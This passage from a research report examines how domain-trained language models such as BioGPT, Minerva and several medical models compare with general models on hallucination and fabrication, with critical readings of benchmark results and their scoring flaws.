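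Luo and colleagues count these three descriptions as successes for BioGPT because the text describes the name or is closely related to it, but all three are false. GPT-2 was wrong about all seven names, so training on abstracts did reduce the number of errors. For the rarest names, however, it replaced obvious nonsense with fabrication. GPT-2's list of numbers is clearly not pharmacology, whereas BioGPT's account of CP-673451 names specific enzymes and animal models, and only someone who knew the compound or looked it up would notice that it is false.

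In another prompt, Luo and colleagues asked for text about the Omicron variants of the COVID-19 virus. BioGPT wrote that researchers had isolated the variants from patients and found them highly pathogenic in mice and ferrets. This claim could not have had a source in the training corpus, which ended before Omicron appeared in late 2021. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that neither model knew about Omicron, but praise BioGPT's text as more fluent and relevant.

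In the paper's best-known example, BioGPT was asked to name a drug that can treat COVID-19 and chose hydroxychloroquine. Many abstracts from early 2020 proposed the drug, so BioGPT probably copied this error from the scientific literature. Hoifung Poon, one of the model's developers, told the news site Futurism that the paper had mentioned a matching entry in MedlinePlus, a US health reference, to show that the answer was not a hallucination. But that entry warns that the drug is unlikely to work. BioGPT also said that European regulators had approved the drug in April 2020 and again in May 2020. They had not approved it at all, so that part looks like fabrication.

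Futurism ran its own tests of BioGPT in March 2023. One output stated that "vaccines are one of the possible causes of autism". When reporters reworded the question, the output denied this but included a claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had left the US market over concerns about autism. BioGPT also fabricated citations. For a question about how many ghosts haunt the average American hospital, it generated a figure of 1.4, attributed to the American Hospital Association. The vaccine answers may partly reflect the corpus, since many abstracts discuss the supposed link to test or reject it, but the corpus can't explain the ghost statistic. Like the complaints about Galactica's demo, these examples don't provide an error rate.

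BioMedLM's developers reported a similar weakness. They fine-tuned the model on health questions and answers from the web, because the base model had learned only to continue PubMed articles and was poorly suited to answering questions. They judged the fine-tuned model's answers generally accurate, but it still hallucinated, especially numbers. It gave the rate of vitamin D deficiency among Americans as about 1 in 10, but the developers found 35% when they checked.

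### The antibiotic-discovery evaluation

In *Large Language Models, scientific knowledge and factuality*, Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2024) systematically tested ten models on questions relevant to antibiotic discovery. The models included BioGPT, its larger version BioGPT-Large, and general models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. They had to define chemical compounds and link compounds with the fungi that make them. Evaluators first checked that the text was fluent and responded to the prompt, and experts then judged whether the text that passed was factual and specific.

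GPT-4 gave factual definitions for 70% of the compounds tested and factual links to fungi in 43.6% of cases. BioGPT-Large, the best of the openly available models, reached 30% on each task with its best prompt. Fluency had improved much more than accuracy.

The models were also biased towards well-known entities. In the fungus task, they tended to name *Aspergillus*, a very common and heavily studied genus of mould. This bias can raise a score as well as lower it, because *Aspergillus* species make many compounds, and a model that names the genus by default will sometimes be right even if it has learned nothing about the compound in question. Galactica was similarly biased towards highly cited papers.

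### How abstracts yield an invented property

One of the compounds was myriocin, a fungal substance that suppresses the immune system by blocking an early step in the production of certain fats. BioGPT described it as a peptide from scorpion venom. No one has traced what caused this error, but the training procedure suggests a likely explanation.

Abstracts often open by defining their subject with a name, the word "is", a kind of molecule, a source and an effect. BioGPT's training data contained this pattern a vast number of times and the word "myriocin" far less often. Suppose the model learned the pattern but almost nothing about myriocin. If 30% of similar abstracts go on to describe a peptide, the model minimizes its average loss over all such sentences by giving "peptide" a probability of 0.3, which means a loss of 1.7 bits whenever that word does come next. An admission of ignorance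 hardly ever appears at that point in an abstract. A model that gave it a probability of one in a million would incur a loss of about 20 bits if it did appear, but this happens so rarely that training does not raise the probability.

Once "peptide" appears in the text, the model continues from it. Many peptides in the literature come from venoms, and many of those venoms come from scorpions, so scorpion venom is a likely continuation. Each word is likely given the words before it, but the finished sentence is false. The method used to choose words can reinforce this. Luo and colleagues generated their own samples with beam search, keeping the five most probable partial texts at each step, which tends to favour stock phrases.

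Every abstract in the corpus could be true and this would still happen.

Abstracts do express uncertainty, but about the state of research. BioGPT's text on xylazine, for example, includes the claim that the drug's effects on the heart and circulation have not been extensively studied in dogs. This is standard wording for an abstract, and the claim may itself be wrong. It is not evidence that the model can detect when it lacks a fact.

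### Narrow data, small size and missing post-training

BioGPT's failures have at least three possible causes, and the comparisons separate them only in part.

The narrow corpus seems to have helped with biomedical facts. BioGPT was right about more of the seven names than GPT-2, a model of almost exactly the same size, and BioGPT-Large did better in the antibiotic evaluation than GPT-Neo, a general model not much larger. Narrow data does harm through what it leaves out. In *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) manually scored 48,000 answers to questions about genes and DNA, and BioGPT and BioMedLM were among the three worst performers. Both models often failed to understand the question, even after the researchers had rewritten it as a sentence to complete. Many of the correct answers, such as a gene's position on a chromosome,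 are also usually found in databases and seldom in abstracts.

Size clearly matters for recall. BioGPT-Large has 1.5 billion weights, over four times as many as BioGPT, and outperformed it in the antibiotic evaluation. The benefit was less consistent on supplied text: the PubMedQA score rose from 78.2% to 81.0%, while the drug–target score barely changed (38.42 and 38.39). This makes sense if extra weights mainly help a model store facts, which it doesn't need when the document is in the prompt. GPT-4's much higher score is harder to interpret because it differs from BioGPT-Large in size, breadth of training text and post-training.

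The effect of post-training is the least certain of the three, since none of these studies compared the same small model with and without training to decline. The ghost answers are probably the clearest sign that post-training was missing. In Shang and colleagues' tests, general models with post-training sometimes declined to answer, mostly on questions about matching DNA sequences, but they did so much less often on other tasks. GPT-4o without web access got 99% of its answers wrong when converting gene names between naming systems, so ordinary post-training would not necessarily have stopped BioGPT from fabricating answers.

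### What replaced them

By 2026, researchers were mostly using large general models for the work BioGPT and BioMedLM were meant to do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that general models such as GPT-5 performed about as well as experts on multiple-choice questions about supplied cancer research papers.

Developers have largely stopped relying on the model's memory to recall facts. *GeneGPT* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gave a general model access to the US government's genetics databases and scored 0.83 out of 1 on an earlier version of the GeneTuring questions. BioMedLM scored 0.08 and BioGPT 0.04, both below the general models GPT-3 (0.16) and ChatGPT (0.12), which had no database access. GeneGenie (2026) and *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*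 (2026) also connect general models to outside sources.

Delmas, Wysocka and colleagues, some of whom worked on the antibiotic evaluation, also built a system that searches the literature for earlier evidence that an organism or chemical has antibiotic activity and records it in a structured database. The system, described in *Accelerating Antibiotic Discovery with Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs*, missed some facts because it processed only abstracts. BioGPT's training corpus also left out the full text of papers.

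Bolton and colleagues argue for a small model on practical grounds that are separate from its accuracy. BioMedLM can run on a laptop, so a hospital can use it without sending patient records to an outside company.

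## Minerva, a general model trained further on mathematics

Google's Minerva, announced in June 2022, started as the general model PaLM and was then trained further on mathematical text, whereas BioGPT and BioMedLM were trained only on biomedical text. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes three versions of Minerva, with about 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Each has a PaLM counterpart that lacks only the extra training, which makes this a cleaner comparison than any in the Galactica paper.

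### Training text with its formulas intact

The new text totaled 38.5 billion tokens, 21 billion from arXiv papers and 17.5 billion from web pages containing mathematics. Each source made up 47.5% of the training mixture. The other 5% was general text that PaLM had already trained on.

Formulas often disappear when developers turn web pages into training text, because pages store equations as code and ordinary cleaning scripts delete code. The Minerva team first extracted the formulas in the notation that mathematicians type, then removed the rest of the markup. In *Minerva*, Google's announcement of the model, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) say that this is how the model learned to use standard mathematical notation.

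The team selected the training data without checking whether the mathematics was right. They kept a web page if its code contained one of two strings that signal a formula, and they dropped papers that were very long or oddly formatted. The resulting data included homework-help sites. The team also cut the bibliography from every paper, so the extra training would have taught Minerva very little about who wrote what.

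| Share correct | PaLM 540B | Minerva 540B | Minerva 540B, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| OCWCourses (undergraduate science problems) | 7.1% | 17.6% | 30.8% |
| GSM8k (school word problems) | 56.5% | 58.8% | 78.5% |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science and mathematics) | 58.7% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

On MATH the share of correct answers nearly quadrupled, to well above Galactica's 20.4%. Even the 8-billion-weight Minerva, at 14.1%, beat the largest PaLM.

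The comparison isn't quite fair because PaLM did not train on an equal amount of additional ordinary text, but the largest Minerva trained on only 26 billion additional tokens, less than one pass through the new material. Practice with the test's format doesn't explain much either. Fine-tuning the smallest PaLM on MATH's own training problems raised its score from 1.5% to only 5.6%.

### What Minerva got wrong

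Lewkowycz and colleagues took 201 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model solved and the 8-billion-parameter model did not, and manually sorted the smaller model's errors by type.

| Type of mistake | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect reasoning | 82 | A player doubles her free throws at each practice and makes 48 at the fifth. The model halves 48 once and gives 24 for the first practice (correct: 3). |
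| Incorrect calculation | 70 | From √400 = √81 + √n, the model concludes that 400 = 81 + n. |
| Misunderstood question | 22 | The question asks for a father's age and the model gives the son's. |
| Incorrect fact | 16 | The model adds polynomials of degree 3 and 5 and says that the result has degree 8 (correct: 5). |
| Solution too short | 4 | The model leaves out key steps and gives a wrong answer. |
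| Invented mathematical object | 4 | In simplifying the cube root of 4⁵ + 4⁵ + 4⁵ + 4⁵, the model introduces a cube root of 1 that comes from nowhere. |
| Other | 3 | |

Reasoning and calculation account for three quarters of the errors. Invented objects, the category closest to fabrication, make up 2%. Adding all the incorrect facts would bring this to 10%, but that probably overcounts fabrication. In the example above, the model seems to have misapplied a real rule, since degrees do add when one multiplies polynomials.

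The larger model could solve all of these problems, and the team kept only those where each model's most common answer had at least 15% of the votes across many attempts, so they are not a random sample of Minerva's failures. Problems that both models got wrong might show a different mix of errors. In 15 other problems, which only the smaller model solved, the larger model's errors were again mostly in reasoning and calculation.

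The test also gives a model few opportunities to fabricate. A MATH problem contains nearly all the information needed to solve it, and the model never has to say who proved a theorem or where the proof was published. The 2% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often Minerva would invent a reference.

### Right answers from wrong steps

MATH scores depend only on the model's final answers, not on anything it wrote before them. A script finds the text after "The final answer is", standardizes the notation and uses algebra software to compare the result with the expected answer.

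One problem is to count the integers from 25 to 250 that are not perfect cubes. This range contains 226 integers, and four are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the answer is 222. In one attempt, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva gave the first cube in the range as 25³, or 15,625, and the last as 250³. It gave the logarithms of these numbers as 4 and 7, calculated 7 − 4 + 1 = 4, and subtracted 4 from 226. The script marked the solution correct, even though it contains several specific false statements that the model made up.

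Lewkowycz and colleagues call such cases false positives. To estimate how common they are, they read the same model's answers to 100 random problems, 20 from each of MATH's five difficulty levels. Among solutions with the correct final answer, below 5% were false positives at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest, with a weighted average of 8%. The 30% figure is based on at most 20 solutions, and probably far fewer, since only those with correct final answers counted.

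False positives are a bigger problem under a more lenient scoring rule, which counts a question as solved if any of 256 attempts gives the right answer. By that rule, the 62-billion-weight model solved 84.5% of MATH. The team read 25 solutions to questions where only one attempt gave the right answer, and found mistakes in 10 of them, four of which were minor. After correcting for false positives, they estimated the true figure at somewhat over 68%.

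Later models still do this. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found false positives in every model tested, and more of them on harder problems. On AIME, a difficult American competition, Meta's general Llama models had much higher rates than Alibaba's Qwen models, which had specialised in mathematics. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights did better than a Llama model with 70 billion, mainly because the Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors. The study counts a skipped step as a flaw, which the Minerva team did not always do. These results suggest that training on mathematics improves the steps as well as the answers, although the two model families differ in many other ways.

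### Majority voting

Minerva got its best scores by attempting each problem many times. For MATH, the team generated 256 solutions per problem, or 64 with the largest model, choosing tokens partly at random so that the solutions differed. They then took the most common final answer.

If a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, one attempt will probably fail, but a vote over 256 attempts will almost certainly succeed. Lewkowycz and colleagues' intuition is that there are many ways to get a problem wrong and usually very few to get it right.

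Now suppose the model makes the same algebra mistake in 45% of its attempts and still gets the right answer in 30%. A single attempt is as likely to be right as before, but the vote will now nearly always be wrong. Voting finds the model's most likely answer, and extra samples only identify that answer with more certainty. By the team's rough estimate, finding which of the two leading answers is more likely takes up to about 4/(p₁ − p₂)² samples, where p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities. By that estimate, 64 samples are enough if the gap is at least about 25 percentage points. In practice the benefit levels off quickly, and 64 samples gave 97% of the accuracy that the team reached with many more.

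The team also tried picking the solution to which the model assigned the highest probability. With this method, the 62-billion-weight model scored 23.8% on MATH, compared with 21.8% for a single random attempt and 42.0% for voting. The probability a model assigns to a text is evidently a poor guide to whether the text is correct.

Researchers have since studied the errors that voting can't remove. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when the model's default answer is wrong and 15 further samples all agree with it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems in its test. Newer models that reason at length before answering may be more prone to such errors. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched models' reasoning mode on and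 off without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on.

Voting would help even less with invented references. If a model has never stored a paper's title, the right title is unlikely to appear among its answers, however many are sampled. Disagreement between the answers could still suggest that the title is a guess.

### Proofs that a computer checks

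Voting compares final answers, so it can miss an invented step, but software that checks proofs line by line will catch one. In Lean, the most popular such system among mathematicians, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. If a model cites a lemma that doesn't exist, the check fails, whether the model learned its mathematics from journals or from homework forums. General models can now write very long Lean proofs. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independently written checkers had accepted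 it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The kernel cannot check whether the formal theorem is the one a paper claims to prove. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, according to a Xena blog passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon.

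### Better reasoning or better recall?

Lewkowycz and colleagues found little evidence that Minerva did well on MATH because its new training text contained the answers. They took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved with the most votes, searched the mathematical web pages for similar text, and read the 250 closest matches. None of the problems appeared in them. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems the model had solved, and it showed no clear tendency to do better on the originals. Minerva did rely on memory for facts such as square roots and trigonometric identities, but these appear on a great many pages.

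Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked more directly at how models use their training text. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and sampled 5 million documents from the models' training text. For each of 80 questions, half factual and half mathematical, they estimated how much each document raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer itself.

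| Answer found among the 500 most influential documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions | 7.4% | 0% |

For the mathematical questions, the influential documents tended to show a method. For questions about the slope of a line, these included code and textbook-style exercises that calculate slopes from other numbers, and the same documents often influenced the answers to several such questions. The answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. The mathematics in this study was much easier than MATH, and the sample covered only a small part of the training text, so the most influential documents may have been missing. Still, the results fit the view that Minerva's extra training taught it methods.

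Vetting seems to have contributed little to the gain. In *OpenWebMath*, Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues (2023) found that small models trained on 14.7 billion tokens of web pages with their formulas preserved outperformed models trained on over 20 times as much general text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a 7-billion-weight model that performed about as well as the largest Minerva after training on 120 billion tokens of web pages filtered for mathematical content. Adding arXiv papers brought no notable improvement on any of the paper's mathematical tests. If the same held for Minerva, the arXiv half of its new text may have contributed less than the web pages.

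A model that has learned to calculate a slope can do so for any two points, even ones that never appeared in its training text. No comparable method can work out who first described a rare protein, so the model must have stored that fact. Minerva's gains on MATH give little reason to think it would be better than PaLM at recalling such facts.

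## Medical models compared with general models

Medicine has many model pairs like PaLM and Minerva. When a company releases a strong general model with downloadable weights, research groups tend to train it further on medical text and publish the result as a medical model. Medicine also has tests specifically for hallucination.

### Med-HALT's seven tasks

One of the earliest such tests comes from Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2023), in *Med-HALT*. It has three reasoning tasks and four memory tasks.

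| Task | The model receives | The model should |
|---|---|---|
| False confidence | An exam question and a randomly chosen option, presented as the correct answer | Judge that option and explain what is wrong with the others |
| None of the above | An exam question with "None of the above" in place of the correct option | Choose "None of the above" |
| Fake questions | A nonsensical medical question | Recognise that it makes no sense |
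| Abstract to link | The abstract of a paper in PubMed | Give the paper's PubMed link |
| Title to link | The title of a paper | Give the paper's PubMed link |
| Number to title | A paper's PubMed number | Give the title |
| Link to title | A PubMed link | Give the title |

The first two tasks each use 18,866 exam questions from India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States. There are also 1,858 fake questions, some written by experts and the rest by GPT-3.5, and 4,916 papers for each memory task.

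The memory tasks most closely resemble a request for a reference. A PubMed link contains the paper's number, which is arbitrary, so nobody can work out the title from it. The reply form includes a field for whether the paper exists, which gives a model some way to avoid inventing a title. GPT-3.5 gave the right title for 0.29% of the numbers, or about 14 papers.

Some of the other scores are doubtful. Falcon 40B, a general model from the United Arab Emirates, scored exactly 40.46% (1,989 papers) on each of number to title, title to link and abstract to link. MPT 7B, a much smaller model from another company, also scored 40.46% on title to link. Two unrelated models are unlikely to have memorised the same number of papers. More likely, they gave a fixed reply, perhaps that the paper does not exist, and the scoring accepted it for that share of the items. If so, Falcon's lead over GPT-3.5 on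 these tasks does not reflect better recall.

The "none of the above" task has a similar weakness, since the right choice is always the same and a model that tends to choose it will do well. Med-HALT also gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong one. Random guessing among four options therefore earns about 0.06 points per question, so the penalty does little to encourage caution.

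Post-training can greatly change a model's hallucination score without any change in how much medical text the model has seen, which matters when comparing medical models with general ones. Pal and colleagues, who tested only general models, ran two versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, the base model and one post-trained for chat. The base model handled 97.3% of the fake questions correctly and the chat model 5.5%. On the "none of the above" task, the scores were 77.5% and 15.0%. The scoring program couldn't read a quarter of the chat model's replies on that task, but it could read every reply to the fake questions.

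### Seven general models and four medical ones

In the late 2025 revision of *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) used Med-HALT to compare seven general models with four medical models. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. MedGemma, Google's medical version of its Gemma 3 model, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%.

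The paper reports a Mann–Whitney U of 27, which has a simple meaning here. Pairing each of the seven general models with each of the four medical ones gives 28 pairings, and U counts how many of them one side wins. The general model did better in 27 pairings and the medical model in one. If the labels "general" and "medical" made no difference, all 330 ways of splitting eleven ranked models into a group of seven and a group of four would be equally likely. Only four of those splits are as lopsided as this one in either direction, and 4 ÷ 330 gives the paper's p-value of 0.012. (The paper also reports an effect size of −0.64. That would fit 23 wins, whereas 27 wins would give a size of about 0.93, so one of the figures is probably a slip.)

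The gap is unlikely to be luck, but the p-value doesn't show what caused it. The general models were mostly larger and newer, and their developers had put far more work into post-training. They included Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's strongest models of 2025, while MedGemma's largest version has 27 billion weights. The first version of the paper compared Meditron and MedAlpaca, medical models built on Meta's models of 2023, with newer general models such as o3-mini. The general models' training data probably also included a good deal of medical literature, since their developers collect text from many sources. Any of these differences could produce 27 wins out of 28 even if the medical text helped.

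Kim and colleagues also tested the same models with different prompts, which is a cleaner comparison because the weights don't change. Asking a model to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 87.6% to over 97%, eliminating at least three quarters of its errors. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, so many of the original errors must have had other causes. They may have been slips in reasoning or failures to recall stored facts.

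Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events. This is consistent with reasoning errors causing more hallucinations than missing facts do, but the answers were about case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models were given each case and had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results or suggest a diagnosis. Missing facts would naturally play a smaller part in these tasks than in naming a paper from its number.

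Search had a less consistent effect. In the first version of the paper, older models and medical models often started with low scores and could gain from search, step-by-step prompting or better instructions. Newer reasoning models started higher and made moderate but consistent gains from step-by-step prompting alone. Search helped less when a model had trouble reconciling the retrieved documents with what it had already learned. Neither search nor step-by-step prompting eliminated hallucination.

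### The age of the base model

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares models of nearly equal size, which removes one of the differences in Kim and colleagues' comparison. The study tested three medical models and one general model on about 21,000 medical questions. The table gives the share of wrong answers, overall and on three of the four question sets.

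| Model | Base model and release | All questions | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA, expert-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 7B, February 2023 | 57.3% | 71.3% | 74.6% | 43.7% |
| Meditron 7B | Llama 2 7B, July 2023 | 55.7% | 71.1% | 74.2% | 34.9% |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | 44.6% | 61.4% | 57.4% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (general) | Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | 20.8% | 22.4% | 29.4% | 20.7% |

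The general model made less than half as many errors as the best medical one. But the models in the table also run from the oldest base at the top to the newest at the bottom. BioMistral and PMC-LLaMA were both trained on papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of full articles, so medical training can't explain why BioMistral did so much better. Its base model, Mistral 7B, was a better starting point than the first LLaMA, which PMC-LLaMA was built on. Without figures for the three older base models, the table can't show whether medical training helped, harmed or made no difference.

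Vankadaru and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination, but most of their questions are multiple-choice, where a wrong answer isn't a fabrication. On MedQA, which has four options per question, random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time. PMC-LLaMA and Meditron were wrong 74.6% and 74.2% of the time, so they may have been doing little more than guessing. The study mainly examined neurons associated with wrong answers and included Llama 3.1 for completeness. It was not designed to measure the effect of medical training.

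### Medical models against their own bases

In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared ten medical language models with the general models they were adapted from. They suspected that earlier studies had made medical models look better than they were by writing prompts to suit them and by not accounting for chance.

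1. For each model separately, they tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples on validation questions, and kept the best. If a medical model came with a recommended format, they used that and varied only the examples.
2. They ran both models in a pair on the test questions.
3. They resampled the test questions 10,000 times and recorded a win or a loss only if the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy excluded zero. Everything else was a tie.

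Three of the ten models had already trained on the exam questions, so the comparison of medical knowledge covers the other seven. Most were tested on 13 question sets, and Clinical Camel on 11.

| Medical model | Wins / ties / losses, no worked examples | Wins / ties / losses, three worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 4 / 9 / 0 | 6 / 7 / 0 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 1 / 9 / 3 | 4 / 9 / 0 |
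| Clinical Camel 70B | 3 / 7 / 1 | 0 / 7 / 4 |
| Meditron 70B | 0 / 8 / 5 | 0 / 9 / 4 |
| Meditron 7B | 0 / 9 / 4 | 0 / 3 / 10 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 0 / 6 / 7 | 1 / 8 / 4 |
| BioMedGPT-LM 7B | 0 / 2 / 11 | 0 / 1 / 12 |
| All | 8 / 50 / 31 | 11 / 44 / 34 |

The medical models most often tied with their base models, and they lost about three or four times as often as they won. BioMistral was the only one that beat its base model under both conditions, and it never lost. Meditron, which was trained on PubMed articles and clinical guidelines, never beat its base model.

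These losses don't necessarily mean that the medical models knew less. When Jeong and colleagues repeated the test without worked examples and allowed the models to output only the letter of an option, the total changed from 8 wins and 31 losses to 15 wins and 13 losses. Meditron 70B went from no wins and five losses to four wins and three losses. More than half of the losses therefore seem to have come from the form of the models' answers, which for instance repeated all the options or included irrelevant text. As with BioMedLM, training on articles may have left these models less suited to answering questions.

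A second set of tests used questions about patients' notes, which resemble journal articles much less. With three worked examples, the ten medical models won 8 comparisons, tied 5 and lost 17. BioMistral lost its advantage on these tests, with one win and two losses. Clinical Camel and Med42-v1 did best on the notes when given no worked examples. Both had trained on conversations and question sets as well as articles. Both also started from a version of Llama 2 with no post-training, so their advantage may have come from learning to follow instructions.

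Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test. The medical models then scored higher on medical knowledge questions, but by only 1.6 percentage points on average. The researchers suggest that general models may already have good medical knowledge, possibly from training on the same articles that were used again to train the medical models.

In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) chose more recent material that the medical models had probably not trained on: 140 clinical cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) and 347 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), all with multiple-choice answers.

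| Medical model and general model | JAMA cases | NEJM cases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM 70B / Llama 3 70B Instruct | 66.4% / 65.0% | 74.1% / 74.6% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B / Llama 3 8B Instruct | 17.9% / 57.1% | 30.0% / 64.3% |
| Med42 70B / Llama 2 70B chat | 52.9% / 45.7% | 56.5% / 43.5% |
| BioMistral 7B / Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 27.9% / 52.1% | 37.2% / 46.4% |
| Meditron 7B / Llama 2 7B chat | 12.9% / 44.3% | 4.9% / 26.8% |

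BioMistral scores far below the general model here, though it never did worse than its base model on medical knowledge in Jeong and colleagues' tests. Part of the reason may be that Dorfner and colleagues compared it with version 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-tuned model, while BioMistral's developers started from version 0.1. The Meditron row has a similar problem, because Meditron 7B was built from plain Llama 2 but is compared with the chat version. A score of 4.9% is also far below what guessing would achieve, so it can't reflect medical knowledge alone. Meditron and PMC-LLaMA gave no comprehensible answers until the researchers rearranged the prompt.

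The most relevant task in Dorfner and colleagues' study is from LongHealth, a test built on 20 fictional patient records. Its questions are about information that isn't in the record, so the right response is to point out that the information is missing. OpenBioLLM 70B did worse than Llama 3 70B Instruct on the LongHealth tasks, especially this one. BioMistral also did worse than the newer Mistral. But JSL-MedMNX, another medical model based on Mistral 7B, did better than Mistral at identifying missing information, although it did worse on the other LongHealth tasks. Its developers haven't disclosed what text it was trained on.

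### Recognising a false answer

A model that invents facts when writing might still notice false statements when reading. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the second ability. The team took 10,000 questions with true answers from PubMedQA and used a general model, Qwen2.5 14B, to write a false answer of similar length for each. Three other models then chose which of the two answers was more accurate. A false answer counted as hard if all three models chose it and easy if only one did. If no model chose a false answer after repeated attempts, the team kept the attempt most similar to the true answer.

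The models in the main test judged whether an answer was a hallucination, working either from memory or with the relevant text in the prompt. The table gives their F1 scores.

| | From memory | Hard answers, from memory | With the relevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models, average | 0.533 | 0.412 | 0.784 |
| Medical models, average | 0.522 | 0.449 | 0.660 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.522 | 0.372 | 0.797 |
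| UltraMedical, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.619 | 0.524 | 0.773 |

From memory, the medical and general models scored about the same overall, with the medical models slightly better on the hard answers. UltraMedical clearly beat its general counterpart, which is some of the better evidence that medical training can help a model tell true from false. The medical models' advantage disappeared when the relevant text was supplied. The general models gained 0.251 on average and the medical models 0.138, and one medical model, OpenBioLLM 8B, got worse. The averages exclude GPT-4o, which scored 0.737 from memory and 0.877 with the text.

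None of the scores from memory is very good. If about half the answers shown were false, as the precision of the weakest models suggests, a program that called every answer a hallucination would score 0.67. Only GPT-4o beat that from memory. Few of the false answers were fabrications as this report uses the term, since 76% were based on a misunderstanding of the question and only 0.5% contained invented methods, statistics or outcomes.

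Pandit and colleagues also allowed the models to reply "not sure". BioMistral still gave a definite answer 99.2% of the time and OpenBioLLM 8B 99.7%, while GPT-4o did so only 33.9% of the time. These results don't show that medical text makes models overconfident, because the general model Llama 3.1 8B gave a definite answer 98.2% of the time and the medical model UltraMedical only 69.7%. Abstaining didn't improve UltraMedical's F1, which was 0.585 with the option and 0.619 when it had to choose.

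Vankadaru and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be wrong. They measured the classifier's performance by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5. With all the questions pooled, the AUROC was 0.80 for Meditron and 0.86 for Llama 3.1.

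For Meditron, much of this signal probably came from recognising which set a question belonged to. It got 74% of the MedQA questions wrong but only 5% of those in an automatically generated set, so the set alone is a good predictor of whether an answer was wrong. Within MedQA, the AUROC was 0.58 for Meditron and 0.79 for Llama 3.1. Meditron's lower score would make sense if it was mostly guessing on MedQA, because lucky and unlucky guesses should produce similar internal activity. Even where the signal was strong, changing the neurons that carried it did not reliably make answers more accurate.

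### The best evidence for medical training

Two studies found that medical models hallucinated less than the general models they were built from. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 131 medical prompts that had previously led GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hallucinate. An automatic detector sorted errors into seven categories, including false medical facts, faulty reasoning, unsafe advice and incorrect or invented references. MedGemma did significantly better than Gemma 3 in every category.

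This is the strongest result in favour of a medical model, and it covers references as well as facts. It also helps in interpreting MedGemma's low scores in Kim and colleagues' study, because a model can score below much larger general models and still improve on its own base. MedGemma hallucinated on 65.1% of the prompts. This rate is high, but the prompts were chosen to be difficult, and two general models of similar size, Qwen3 32B and QwQ 32B, hallucinated on 77.4% and 80.2%.

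The detector was right on 81.9% of 260 trial cases, and Pan and colleagues corrected the overall rates for this. Random mistakes by the detector would tend to shrink a difference between two models rather than create one, but a bias towards the style of medical writing could create one. MedGemma's training also included fine-tuning on medical tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of medical text from the effect of learning how to answer. The two medical models in the study had an average rate of 64%, against 67% for the general models, a difference too small to mean much with 131 prompts.

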